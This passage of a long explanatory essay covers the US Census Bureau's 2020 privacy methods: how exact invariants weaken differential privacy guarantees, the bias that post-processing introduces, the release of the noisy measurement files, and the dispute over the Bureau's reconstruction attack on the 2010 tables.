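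They proved that if two files agree on the mandated figures and differ in k records, the chance of any set of outputs under one file is at most e^((1+γ)kε) times its chance under the other, for some γ between −1 and 1. The γ comes from the rescaling, which divides by the chance that the noise produces a permitted output. That chance can differ between the two files, so the rescaling can raise or lower the ratio, and in the worst case it doubles the exponent to 2kε.

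Suppose two blocks have 7 and 5 residents, and the agency must publish their total of 12 exactly. It adds noise to each count in the same halving pattern it used for Dana's block earlier. If the agency didn't have to publish the exact total, moving one person between the blocks could change the odds of an output by a factor of four, from a factor of two for each count.

Because the total is fixed, the two errors must cancel. If we ignore the tiny chance of a negative count, the agency publishes "7 and 5" with probability 3/5, "8 and 4" or "6 and 6" with probability 3/20 each, and so on. If one person had lived on the other block, so that the true counts were 6 and 6, the probability of "7 and 5" would have been 3/20. The ratio between the two probabilities of "7 and 5" is still four, and γ is zero.

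But the observer is now right more often. With independent noise, the two counts sometimes pointed to different blocks and the observer had to guess, so an observer who began at 50 percent would place the person on the right block two times in three. Now the counts always point to the same block, and the observer is right four times in five. The cap on the odds is the same in both cases, so a reader could not detect the change from ε alone.

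Gong and Meng prefer their approach because it gives researchers a single, fully described probability model for the errors. An optimisation step after the noise is added makes the errors much harder to describe. The drawback of their approach is that drawing noise that obeys many constraints at once is computationally difficult. Research on this problem continues. *A Maximum Entropy Implementation of Differential Privacy Under Linear Invariants* (2026) is one attempt to find noise that satisfies such constraints while staying as close to independent as possible.

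### Swapping as differential privacy

Once a guarantee may include exceptions, methods that nobody designed with differential privacy in mind can qualify for it. Bailie and colleagues showed this for a version of swapping, the method that the Bureau had abandoned partly because it had no formal guarantee. Their Permutation Swapping Algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort households into groups that match on chosen characteristics, such as having the same number of people and being in the same county.
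2. Select each household at random with probability p, the swap rate. If this selects only one household in a group, draw again.
3. Shuffle the locations of the selected households within each group so that none of them keeps its own.

They tried it on the 1940 census of Massachusetts, swapping half of the households between counties. One run of the algorithm changed Nantucket's count from 593 owned and 432 rented dwellings to 471 owned and 554 rented. The county's total stayed at 1,025, and the state's totals of owned and rented dwellings did not change. When households swap only with others of the same size, the number of households of each size also stays exact in every place, as do all the characteristics of the larger area.

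Swapping cannot satisfy the ordinary definition, for the same reason that exact state totals cannot. Among files that agree on everything swapping leaves unchanged, however, the algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy, the version with no δ. If b is the number of households in the largest group, then

ε = ln(b + 1) − ln(p / (1 − p))

for every swap rate above zero up to a threshold, which is close to 100 percent when groups are large. With settings resembling those of 2010, where outsiders put the swap rate at 2 to 4 percent, ε comes out between 18.29 and 19. That is not the guarantee of the real 2010 census. The Bureau has never fully disclosed its procedure, and what is public differs from this algorithm in several ways.

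Bailie and colleagues also calculated what the algorithm would have achieved on the 2020 census:

| Households swap between | Households in the largest group | ε at a 5% swap rate | ε at a 50% swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counties in the same state | 13,475,623 | 19.36 | 16.42 |
| Tracts in the same county, same household size | 939,185 | 16.70 | 13.75 |
| Blocks in the same block group, same household size | 4,549 | 11.37 | 8.42 |

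The method in the bottom row moves households only within their own neighbourhood and publishes that neighbourhood's characteristics exactly. It has the lowest values of ε, but they are low because the exact figures already reveal so much that less remains to protect, so they don't show that the method gives the strongest protection. In the extreme case, an agency could declare its entire confidential file exact, publish it, and truthfully report ε = 0.

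### Why ε cannot rank the two systems

All the main 2020 census releases together have an ε of 126.78 under the Bureau's conversion. Swapping would have had an ε below 20 for the same releases, and it also satisfies a form of differential privacy, but these facts do not show that it is safer.

Bailie and colleagues argue that ε has no meaning until an agency specifies four other things: which datasets the guarantee covers, which of them it compares with one another, what counts as a single change, and how it measures the difference between outputs. Swapping is stricter than the 2020 system on the last two, because it protects a whole household instead of one person and uses pure differential privacy instead of the weaker version based on ρ. But it makes far fewer comparisons between datasets because it holds many more figures exact.

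Neither system's list of exact figures contains all of the other's, so comparing the lists doesn't show which system made the larger exceptions. Any form of swapping keeps the national number of people aged 25 to 34 exact, which the 2020 system did not do. But the 2020 system kept the number of occupied group quarters exact on every block, and swapping does not have to.

The systems can instead be compared by how well they resist attack. In the Bureau's experiments, swapping half of all households gave roughly the same protection against reconstruction as the TopDown algorithm. From this, Bailie and colleagues infer, very crudely, that an ε of 15.19 for households under swapping protects about as well as an ε of 52.83 for persons under the 2020 system. The inference depends on one type of attack, and critics dispute what the Bureau's experiments show, but it suggests how misleading a direct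 comparison of ε values can be.

### Whether the exceptions mattered

The Bureau's defenders can argue, largely correctly, that the 2020 exceptions were few, public and nearly harmless. The exact figures include nearly six million housing counts, one for each block where somebody might live, but only 52 counts of people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) listed the exceptions in the month the redistricting file appeared, and PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* repeats the list for data users.

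The state totals also pose a tiny practical risk, because using one to learn whether a particular person was counted would require a list of everyone else in the state, and nobody has such a list. Housing unit counts reveal little new, since anyone can count the houses on a street and the Bureau already gives the counts to local governments.

However, this defence relies on assumptions about what outsiders know, and the Bureau adopted differential privacy largely to avoid them. The assumptions are very safe for state populations and somewhat less safe for blocks. If a block has one housing unit and no group quarters, an observer knows that every noisy figure for the block describes a single household. If a small group home has only one resident, listing it as occupied confirms that the resident was there on census day. Somebody might already know both facts, but the proof covers neither.

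Cho and Awan (2024), in *Formal Privacy Guarantees with Invariant Statistics*, also redefine neighbouring datasets as ones that fit the exact figures. They conclude that the effective guarantees of the 2020 census are "weaker than advertised". This finding concerns the formal guarantee, so the practical risk could still be low. As evidence on practical risk, Bailie and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Protivash and others in which reconstruction attacks on differentially private data could become more successful as the number of exact figures grew.

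The 2020 exceptions probably exposed few people, and certainly revealed much less than exact block populations would have. The weakest part of the reply is its claim that the exceptions were public. The Bureau published the list, but did not explain as clearly how the exceptions affected the guarantee. In April 2022, Abowd and colleagues left that question to a separate paper. Bureau staff had examined it in a 2019 technical report, but when Bailie and colleagues published their proof, they knew of no earlier analysis that covered both steps of the algorithm. By then, people had been using the redistricting file for more than three years.

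### Putting the exceptions in the promise

The Bureau chose differential privacy in 2017 and finalised its exceptions three years later. The exceptions came from the Constitution, the law on checking addresses and the upkeep of the address list, all of which predated the theorem. *Better Privacy Theorists for Better Data Stewards* (Seeman, 2024) argues that existing laws and policies created substantial gaps between what the theory offered and what the census system delivered. It also argues that researchers often made matters worse by describing the theory's properties as if the finished system had them.

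Routine data processing can change the guarantee in the same way. The Bureau fills in missing records by copying other people's, so one person's answers may appear in the file twice. Bailie and colleagues calculate that one copy quadruples that person's ρ. The 2020 guarantee protects the records after this copying, which is not quite the same as protecting the people who answered.

Before adopting a formal guarantee, an institution can look for such conflicts by asking its lawyers and operations staff which outputs the method must not alter. It can then ask whether each one needs to be exact. The treatment of tribal areas shows an alternative, since a large privacy-loss budget can make a figure nearly exact, and the proof still covers the resulting privacy loss.

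Any remaining exceptions should appear in the same sentence as the parameter. For the redistricting file, the promise might have read: "Our tables are similarly likely, within a limit of ρ = 2.63, under any two possible census files that differ in one person's record but have the same state populations and, on every block, the same numbers of housing units and of occupied group quarters of each type. We promise nothing about what someone could learn from those figures, which we publish exactly."

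## The cost of making noisy counts look like ordinary data

Almost every other figure in the redistricting file contains noise, but the figures look like ordinary counts. None is negative or fractional, and the block counts in a county add up to the county's total. The Census Bureau achieved this through post-processing, the last step of the TopDown algorithm. Post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee and makes many small-area counts more accurate, but it also introduces errors that don't average out and are hard to describe.

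### Why the Bureau wanted ordinary-looking counts

Noise can make a small count negative, and reconciling several noisy answers to the same question can produce fractions. Abowd and colleagues note that people might find it strange to read that an area had −1.3 residents of some kind. The National Academies say more firmly that data users need non-negative whole numbers for official purposes.

The Bureau's software, which makes tables by counting records, imposed the same requirement. Counting every table from one set of records also makes the tables agree with one another. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* explains that planning for these systems starts early in the decade, so a privacy method chosen in 2017 had to fit the systems that already existed.

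The law on redistricting data had a less direct effect. By 2018 the Bureau had agreed with the states' representatives that the file would contain 262 figures for each of 8.6 million areas. Every figure needed a value, so the Bureau could not merge small groups or leave them out. State and local offices then wrote software to load the files as soon as they appeared.

Courts also expect a single count. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2023), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System*, cite Karcher v. Daggett, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that the census contains errors but did not let states use those errors to justify unequal districts. They knew of no redistricting case after the 2020 census in which map drawers, expert witnesses or judges had allowed for the new noise.

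In *Noisy Measurements Are Important, the Design of Census Products Is Much More Important* (Abowd, 2023), John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist during the 2020 Census, says that senior executives, himself included, insisted on output in the form of records. Because a record contains all of a person's characteristics, the program had to measure every combination of them. It made about 16 billion noisy measurements to produce 1.5 billion independent published figures. The query for the full set of combinations received far more of the privacy-loss budget than the query that matched the published tables.

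### What the theorem covers

The post-processing theorem has a short proof. Let M be the method that adds the noise, and let A be any fixed procedure that works on the noisy figures without access to the confidential file. For any set E of final outputs, let S be the set of noisy figures that A turns into a member of E. Then

P(A(M(x)) ∈ E) = P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ = e^ε × P(A(M(x′)) ∈ E) + δ.

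The final output therefore satisfies the same inequality as the noisy figures, with the same ε and δ. If A uses randomness of its own, the argument holds for each possible random choice, and so for the average over those choices.

The proof doesn't depend on what A does. If A replaced every block's population with 7, the result would still be differentially private, though useless. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that the cleaned figures are close to the truth.

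### A hundred empty blocks

Suppose an area has 100 empty blocks and one block with 1,000 residents. The agency adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each block's count. About half of the empty blocks now have negative counts, which the agency wants to remove.

It could change each negative count to zero. The positive errors would remain, and they average 5 × √(2/π), or about 4 people. They occur in half of the blocks, so the average empty block would gain about 2 people, and the 100 blocks would gain about 200 in total.

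Now suppose the program has already fixed the area's total at 1,000. It must then subtract the 200 extra people from the block counts. If it subtracts them all from the large block, that block's population falls to about 800. If it instead reduces all the counts by the same percentage, the large block falls to about 833.

A least-squares adjustment looks for the non-negative counts that add up to 1,000 and have the smallest sum of squared differences from the noisy ones. The solution subtracts the same number t from every noisy count and changes anything below zero to zero. The people who remain in the empty blocks must then equal the number taken from the large one:

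100 × (average of the noise above t, counting smaller values as zero) = t.

With this noise, t is about 8.6. Only about four of the 100 empty blocks have noise larger than that, and they are left with a combined count of about nine people.

| Method | Large block | All the empty blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the negative counts | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Change negatives to zero | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
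| The same, with the large block absorbing the surplus | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| The same, with every count scaled down | 833 | 167 | 1,000 |
| Least squares with a fixed total | 991 | 9 | 1,000 |

These figures are averages over many draws of the noise, before rounding to whole numbers. In a single draw, the total in the first row would typically be wrong by about 50 people, too high as often as too low. Changing negatives to zero reduces the typical error in an empty block from 5 people to about 3.5, but it makes the total too high by about 200 nearly every time.

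All five methods give the same privacy guarantee, so an agency cannot use the privacy parameter to choose between them. If the large block is a town that receives funding per resident, one method lowers its population count by a fifth and another by less than one percent. Choosing the method is therefore a policy decision, even if it appears only as a line of code. The TopDown algorithm uses least squares, though with many more constraints than this example. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that many other ways of fitting and rounding the same noisy measurements could also give useful results.

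### Why no method avoids the cost

The bias comes from requiring that no count be negative. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) proves that a least-squares adjustment adds no bias when it only makes the counts add up to fixed totals. Bias appears when the counts must also be non-negative. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) shows that an agency cannot avoid this bias by choosing a better adjustment or by restricting the noise so that it never produces a negative count.

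The Bureau's own team proved a related result about accuracy. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2021), in *An Uncertainty Principle is a Price of Privacy-Preserving Microdata*, consider d separate counts, such as the populations of a county's blocks, together with their sum. An agency willing to publish negative numbers can answer all of these with an expected squared error of 8/ε² each, however large d is. An agency that publishes records has to give something up:

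- If it keeps the sum about that accurate, the squared error of some individual counts can grow in proportion to log²(d).
- If it keeps every individual count about that accurate, the squared error of the sum can grow in proportion to d².

The penalties are somewhat smaller under the ρ version of differential privacy that the census used. They almost disappear in areas where all the counts are large, because the noise rarely pushes a large count below zero. The hard cases, which have many zeros and a few small positive counts, are common in census tables because most blocks have no residents in most of the 2,016 detailed categories.

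Methods other than differential privacy also have this problem. Abowd points out that the statistical office for England and Wales added a different kind of noise to its 2021 census tables, removed the negative values and made the tables fit fixed totals. On average, low counts in those tables are slightly too high and high counts are slightly too low.

Abowd also gives a good reason to accept some bias. Post-processing identifies the cells that are probably empty, and more than 90 percent of the true zeros appear as zeros in the published tables. Without it, the tables would show small positive and negative counts in millions of categories that have nobody in them.

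### How large the errors were

For several years, outsiders could compare the new system's output only with the swapped figures from 2010, because they had neither the confidential file nor the noisy measurements. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, made the first independent estimate of the errors in both systems relative to the confidential file. They used three sets of figures from the 2010 census:

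- the official results, protected by swapping;
- a TopDown run that the Bureau released in April 2023 along with its noisy measurements;
- an earlier TopDown run with the same final settings.

Swapping had left the total population of every block exact, so researchers could measure the TopDown errors in those totals directly. The true counts by race were unknown, but the noisy measurements equal the true counts plus noise that averages zero. Subtracting these measurements from the post-processed counts cancels the true counts, and averaging the differences over thousands of areas removes most of the noise, leaving an estimate of the average bias. Comparing the two TopDown runs showed how much the results varied by chance.

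Before post-processing, the noisy measurements missed a block's total population by 39.1 people on average, and half of all populated blocks have 23 residents or fewer. Post-processing reduced the average error to 4.9 people. It improves the poor counts for small areas by combining them with better measurements for larger areas.

The Bureau has estimated that missed and wrongly included people cause an average error of 5.5 people in a block's count, and that other mistakes, such as putting a house in the wrong place, add 1.5. The noise was about as large a problem as these ordinary census errors. Kenny and colleagues roughly calculated that it raised the variance of block populations by about 75 percent. It made little difference in large areas such as counties.

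For racial and ethnic groups, the TopDown algorithm and swapping had errors of similar size at nearly every level of geography. A typical error in a block's count for one group was about 3 people, which can exceed the size of the group. The noisy measurements had much larger errors, especially for Hispanic and multiracial residents, because estimating those populations requires adding many noisy counts.

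These results support the critics on total population, where swapping introduced no error, and the Bureau on race. The estimates for race are less certain because they rely on very noisy measurements and only one set of swapped figures. Errors in particular places can also be large even when the average bias is near zero.

Post-processing left a small but systematic bias in total population. Small blocks gained 2 or 3 people on average and large blocks lost about as many, the same direction as in the empty-block example. Block groups and voting districts that were between 30 and 70 percent non-White lost about 1 to 3 people.

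More troubling, separate runs of the algorithm made similar errors in the same places. The correlation between the two runs' errors in total population was 0.45 for blocks, 0.62 for block groups and 0.57 for towns and other places. It was about zero for census tracts, which had their own noisy measurements. The highest correlation was 0.63, for the voting-age population of places. Kenny and colleagues square that figure and conclude that about 40 percent of the variation is systematic, which is probably too low. If an area's error consists of a fixed part and a random part that changes with each run, the systematic share equals the correlation itself, which would be 63 percent.

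Data users therefore cannot treat the errors in the published tables as independent noise of a known size, even though the Bureau published the exact distribution of the noise it added. Differential privacy's transparency applies fully to the noisy measurements, but much less to the tables people use.

### Implausible results in small places

Post-processing removed negative populations but left other impossible results. The National Academies found that the redistricting file often reported fewer people than occupied homes for the same area. Some blocks had residents but only vacant housing, and others had occupied homes but no residents.

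These contradictions arose because the algorithm processed people and housing units separately. Joining them would have required much more noise, because changing one household can change the count of people by as many as a household can hold. The Bureau had warned users not to calculate household size from this file, but local planners need such figures to check their own estimates.

Other results are merely suspicious. In a comment on *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Simon Kissane gave the example of Kiryas Joel, a New York village of Hasidic Jews. The 2020 figures show 17 Native Americans and 12 Native Hawaiians or Pacific Islanders there. Kissane doubted these numbers but could not tell whether they came from noise, mistakes on the forms or real residents. A count of −4 would have been obviously noisy, but post-processing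 removed such signs by giving every figure the form of an ordinary count.

Swapping could also produce odd results. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* reports that in 2010 the Bureau swapped the data of a White couple living on Liberty Island, the site of the Statue of Liberty, with those of an Asian household.

### The request for the noisy measurements

Researchers who wanted to be able to calculate the errors asked for the noisy measurements themselves. At a workshop in December 2019, William Sexton, one of the system's designers, said that the Bureau could release them, but that its resources were limited and it was waiting to hear what users wanted. On August 12, 2021, the day the redistricting file came out, 62 researchers wrote to the Bureau to ask for them. The Census Project's *How the Census Bureau can help promote accurate research* (2022) reports a similar recommendation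 made that year by Erica Groshen and Daniel Goroff, who suggested unbiased estimates of the published figures as an alternative.

Justin Phillips, a political scientist at Columbia University, filed a freedom-of-information request in July 2022 through Harvard Law School's Election Law Clinic and sued in October. The U.S. Census Bureau refused the request on December 1. The Bureau wrote that it had deleted the noisy measurements from the 2010 demonstration data in March (U.S. Census Bureau, 2022). It had made about 700 such files, each about 950 gigabytes, and considered them temporary. It withheld the 2020 file under Title 13 but offered Phillips the chance to apply for access at a secure research centre.

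The use of Title 13 is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's guarantee. The budget of ρ = 2.63 covered the release of every noisy measurement, whether or not the Bureau published it. A lawyer could consistently approve the tables and refuse the measurements, because the tables contain less information than the measurements, but would be applying a different standard from the one in the proof.

Abowd gives a more practical explanation. In his account, the noisy measurements were safe to publish, but the production system had stored them together with confidential information, so the Bureau could not hand over the existing files. Staff had to write new software to extract the measurements while also working on official products that were already late.

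The Bureau changed course while the suit was pending. According to the American Redistricting Project's case summary, the Bureau promised in January 2023 to recreate and release a noisy file for 2010, and on March 27 it promised the 2020 file too. Phillips dropped the suit two weeks later, after the Bureau agreed to a deadline. The 2010 file came out on April 3 and the 2020 redistricting file on June 15. The measurements behind the larger Demographic and Housing Characteristics File followed on October 23. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census DHC Noisy Measurement File* (2023) describes them as a research product, not official counts.

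It is unclear how much the suit achieved. In January 2024 the court declined to order the government to pay Phillips's legal fees. According to Blutstein's (2024) summary of the ruling in *Court opinion issued Jan. 22, 2024*, Phillips had won a firm release date, but the Bureau had been preparing to release such records well before the request and had reasonable grounds for its refusal.

### What it takes to use them

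The published files were hard to use. McCartan, Simko and Imai (2023) report in *Making Differential Privacy Work for Census Data Users* that the documentation for the redistricting measurements was about eight pages long and did not explain the variable codes. Before they could analyze the measurements, they had to copy the codes from the Bureau's program and run experiments to work out the order of the numbers. The files also use a nested format that standard statistical tools cannot analyze directly.

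The files are also hard to use because they contain several estimates of the same number. In one of their illustrations, a noisy table for an area shows 1,050 non-Hispanic children, 204 Hispanic children, 10,050 non-Hispanic adults and 1,812 Hispanic adults. Adding the two Hispanic figures gives an estimate of 2,016 Hispanic residents, but the area's other tables, such as ethnicity alone and ethnicity by race, give different estimates. The best single figure is a weighted average in which less noisy estimates count for more.

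The areas used for the noisy counts don't match the usual census areas either. The Bureau split counties and tracts wherever they contained tribal land, and drew special block groups to reduce errors. To estimate the population of a school district, a researcher should add up the tracts that lie entirely inside it, then the special block groups in what remains, then the leftover blocks. Adding up blocks alone is simpler but brings in much more noise.

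McCartan and colleagues asked the Bureau to do this work once for everyone by publishing a labelled table with one estimate and one margin of error for each statistic, like those in its yearly American Community Survey. Without something like this, few people will benefit from the noisy files. *Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (2023) observes that most analysts lack the background or the computing power to correct for the noise.

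Abowd replied that the files were experimental and that researchers who wanted better ones should raise grants to help pay for them. He thought changing the official tables would be more useful. The Bureau could use the whole privacy-loss budget on the 262 figures it publishes for each area and do very little post-processing. Many entries would be negative, but the noise would not bias any of them, and users could calculate the uncertainty for a new voting district by adding the variances of its parts.

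The Bureau has already published its detailed file on racial, ethnic and tribal groups in roughly this way. The file contains about 500 million statistics, and nearly all of them are noisy measurements published with margins of error. The Bureau could do this because it had dropped the requirement to produce records and could give less detail for small groups. For the redistricting file, it had agreed to the format in 2018, three years before it set the final privacy budget.

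## The disputed evidence for the threat and for the cost

The errors that noise and post-processing brought into the 2020 figures were worth accepting only if the older method had left people exposed and no method with smaller errors would have protected them. The Census Bureau's main evidence was an experiment in which its staff attacked its own 2010 tables. Critics replied that the attack did little better than guesswork. Outsiders who tried to estimate the new system's errors met a similar objection, that they had measured those errors against the wrong figures.

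### Rebuilding the 2010 records

In 2010, one census block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists this person as White, another as a man aged 25 to 29, and a third as not Hispanic. The Census Bureau never published these details together, but anyone can combine the tables.

For larger blocks, a computer can do the same by solving equations. Every published count is a sum over unknown records, so the computer looks for a list of people that reproduces all the counts. Abowd, Adams and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from 2010, as they report in their full account of the experiment, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). Their program took the first list it found that fitted the tables. That list had 308,745,538 records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

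Two of the tables give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups on every block. The groups are single years up to 21 and mostly five-year ranges after that. This left only race, ethnicity and the precise age within a group in doubt. The Bureau made the tables after swapping, so the rebuilt records copy the swapped file, including its errors.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a match. When staff compared the rebuilt records with the original confidential answers, 46.6 percent agreed on everything, including exact age in years. When the age only had to fall in the right group, 91.9 percent agreed.

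Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of lists fit the same tables, so a match with one of them proves little. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating, without confidential data, the largest share of each block's records that could differ between any two lists that fit the tables. That share is zero on 70 percent of inhabited blocks when age is recorded only by group, so only one list is possible for each of them. These blocks average about 22 residents but together contain 97 million people. Nationwide, no two lists that fit the tables can differ in more than 20.1 percent of their records.

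That settles the technical point in the Bureau's favour, because it shows that an outsider could rebuild much of the swapped file and know which parts were right. The calculation also shows how privacy losses build up as an agency publishes more. Leaving out two of the tables on race reduces the number of people living on blocks with a single possible list to 82.9 million.

### Putting names to the records

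A rebuilt record has no name. To find one, an attacker needs another file with names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, and looks for people whose block, sex and age match a rebuilt record. The attacker then copies the race and ethnicity from that record to the matching person. The Bureau counted a match as confirmed if its confidential file had the same person on that block with the same details.

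In the first version of the experiment, staff used commercial data from around 2010. They found matches for 45 percent of the population and confirmed 38 percent of those matches, which amounted to about 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population. They then repeated the attack with the names, addresses and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. The National Academies report that the confirmed share rose to 58 percent.

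Bureau officials presented these results differently. Deputy director Ron Jarmin wrote in a February 2019 blog post that the rebuilt data had limited accuracy and that only someone with internal census files could confirm a match. Chief scientist John Abowd called the results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", according to the blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). An attacker using the commercial data would have gotten three in five matches wrong.

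### How much was chance

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had never compared its attack with random guessing. They filled 10,000 imaginary blocks of realistic sizes with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national distribution. When they then drew more age-sex combinations at random, the block contained a matching person 52.6 percent of the time.

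To include race and ethnicity, they assumed that everyone on a block belonged to its largest group, which is correct for 77.8 percent of people. Guesswork should therefore match on all the characteristics 40.9 percent of the time (0.526 × 0.778). The Bureau had reported a match rate of 46.48 percent for its reconstruction, using exact ages.

They also noticed that the Bureau's match rate rose with the size of the block, although small blocks should be the easiest to reconstruct. Chance would produce this pattern, because a large block probably contains somebody of almost any description. But on blocks with fewer than ten people, the reconstruction clearly beat chance, matching just over 20 percent of records on all the characteristics. Random guessing got age and sex alone right in 2.6 percent of cases.

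Abowd and colleagues replied that the simulation overcounted matches, because several guesses could match the same resident. Suppose a block has five men and five women, all aged 30. Ten guesses of "woman, 30" would all succeed in the simulation. The Bureau removed each resident from the pool after one match, so it would count only five of those guesses.

This criticism of the 40.9 percent is fair, but the critics' main complaint still holds. When the Bureau's team later tested guesswork by its own counting rule, assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block worked about as well as the reconstruction. With the commercial data, this guess was right for 45.9 percent of matches, compared with 41.2 percent for the reconstruction. With the census's own names and ages, the figures were 76.6 and 77.9 percent. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census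 Re-identification Attack*, had called such guessing a "non-attack", because census tables are meant to be used to learn what most people on a block are like. The national rates of 17 and 58 percent are therefore very little help in judging how much the attack added to guessing.

### People who differ from their neighbours

The better evidence concerns a much smaller group. Abowd and colleagues imagine a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident. Anyone who guesses "White" will be right nine times in ten, and could make the same guess if one of the White residents had never answered the census. But without the Asian resident's record, the tables would show no Asian residents on the block, so an attacker who learns this person's race from the tables has learned it from that person's own answer.

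The team therefore looked at the 3.4 million people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block, were each the only person of their sex and age group there, and lived on a block with only one possible list of records. The table shows how many of them the attacker could match, and how often the attacker then got their race and ethnicity right. It also gives results for other ways of protecting the same 2010 data.

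| What the attacker uses | Matches, commercial data | Right | Matches, census names and ages | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records rebuilt from the 2010 tables | 587,000 | 95.4% | 2,418,000 | 95.2% |
| The block's commonest race and ethnicity | 649,000 | 3.3% | 2,418,000 | 2.5% |
| A random guess in proportion to the block's groups | 649,000 | 20.9% | 2,418,000 | 20.2% |
| Records rebuilt after swapping 5% of households | 723,000 | 98.2% | 3,194,000 | 97.4% |
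| Records rebuilt after swapping 50% of households | 485,000 | 76.4% | 2,014,000 | 77.9% |
| Records rebuilt after the 2020 method | 193,000 | 21.7% | 671,000 | 21.8% |

This is strong evidence that the 2010 tables revealed some people's answers and that the 2020 method would have stopped this attack. Swapping half of all households protected this group far less well than the 2020 method did, so the rough equivalence that Bailie and colleagues drew between the two methods does not hold here. Swapping also made most of the published figures much less accurate. Withholding figures under the rules of the 1980 census would have removed up to 87.7 percent of the redistricting tables for blocks. However, the Bureau designed all of these alternatives itself, and its experimental swapping did not concentrate on small blocks as the 2010 procedure had, so a different design might have done better.

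The proven exposure is also much smaller than the first reports suggested. With the commercial data, the attacker was right about 560,000 people in this group, or about one American in 550. With nearly perfect data, the attacker was right about 2.3 million, still under 1 percent of the population. Looser conditions include more people but make the attack less reliable. More than half of the attacker's matches were right for the roughly 23.8 million people who differed from the majority on blocks with fewer than 100 residents.

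The 95 percent figure may also overstate an outsider's success rate. Staff used the confidential file to select people who really did differ from their neighbours. An outsider would have to choose from rebuilt records that looked different, and swapping had moved some of those in from elsewhere.

### What counts as a disclosure

It is harder to say whether any of this would have hurt anyone. The National Academies know of no case in which somebody outside the Bureau identified a person from swapped census tables. *It's None of Their Damn Business* (Ruggles and Magnuson, 2023) examined 230 newspaper articles that raised concerns about census privacy and found that only five mentioned disclosure to anyone outside the government. Six southern states, including Florida and Georgia, already publish the self-reported race of registered voters. Kenny and colleagues estimate that such public files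 cover about 40 million Americans.

Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only an example, and that the same method could reveal whether someone was in a same-sex marriage, had an adopted child or housed more people than the lease allowed. Such disclosures would be much more serious, and the claim is plausible because the 2010 tables also covered households. But the team did not try to reconstruct households, so there is no measured success rate for inferring these facts. Ruggles was still disputing the threat in *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong* (2024).

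Some of the disagreement is about what an agency should prevent, and better experiments would not resolve it. Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of North Carolina voters from their full names and were wrong 19.0 percent of the time. When they added census figures protected by the 2020 method at its final settings, the error rate fell to 10.2 percent. They had found earlier that such predictions worked as well with the new method's figures as with figures protected by swapping. In their view, voters may reasonably feel they have lost privacy if a stranger can predict their race this well.

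In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), Bureau staff and colleagues faulted the earlier analysis for treating a general inference about a population as a breach of confidentiality. Differential privacy does not limit such inferences, as the example of Bob in Montana showed. No value of ρ allows a statistician to publish the racial makeup of a neighbourhood while preventing guesses about a respondent's race.

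### The redistricting simulations

The same group produced the most prominent study of the cost. Kenny and colleagues submitted a working paper to the Bureau just before its May 28, 2021 comment deadline and published a revised version in *Science Advances* later that year. They ran the same redistricting analyses on the April 2021 demonstration data and the published 2010 figures, treating each set as exact because states and courts do. Some analyses tested whether districts had equal populations. Another simulated district maps and used official election results to see whether a judgment about partisan gerrymandering would change depending on which figures were used.

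They found that under the new method, population differences between districts could be at least five times as large as the apparent limit. A plan that seemed to keep its districts within 0.1 percent of one another, for example, might really have a gap of 0.5 percent. The population errors were strongly correlated with an area's racial diversity and fell disproportionately on minority groups and Democratic voters. They concluded that the change of method could alter both how states drew districts and how others judged the results.

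No state drew districts from the April 2021 version. Partly because of comments like these, the Bureau chose a larger budget for the final file. The group's later study of the final settings found that racially mixed areas still lost people, but only a few each. The 2021 study was therefore a useful warning about a draft, but its figures are a poor guide to the published 2020 census.

### Choosing the baseline

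danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy raised a different objection. As boyd and Sarathy explain in *Differential Perspectives* (2022), outsiders could compare the demonstration data only with the published 2010 figures, which swapping had already changed. The Bureau's leaders knew that this was a comparison of apples and oranges, but expected their own staff to recheck any problem that outsiders reported. Many data users did not understand this, or had nothing else to use. boyd and Sarathy criticised the redistricting study for ignoring the biases that swapping might have introduced.

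Treating swapped counts as the truth can lead to a large mistake. Suppose that swapping and the new method each miss the size of a racial group on a block by about 3 people, and that their errors are independent. The two published counts will then typically differ by √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 people. Someone who assumes the swapped count is correct will attribute an error of about 4.2 people to the new method instead of 3, and none to swapping.

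Kenny and colleagues replied that this problem did not affect their main results. Swapping had left total and voting-age populations exact, so for those figures they were in effect comparing the new method with the confidential file. Their tests of equal population used only such totals, and their partisan simulations added only official election results. They also argued that they wanted to learn what would happen if the Bureau changed its method and everyone kept using the figures as before. For that purpose, the old figures are the right comparison even if they contain errors.

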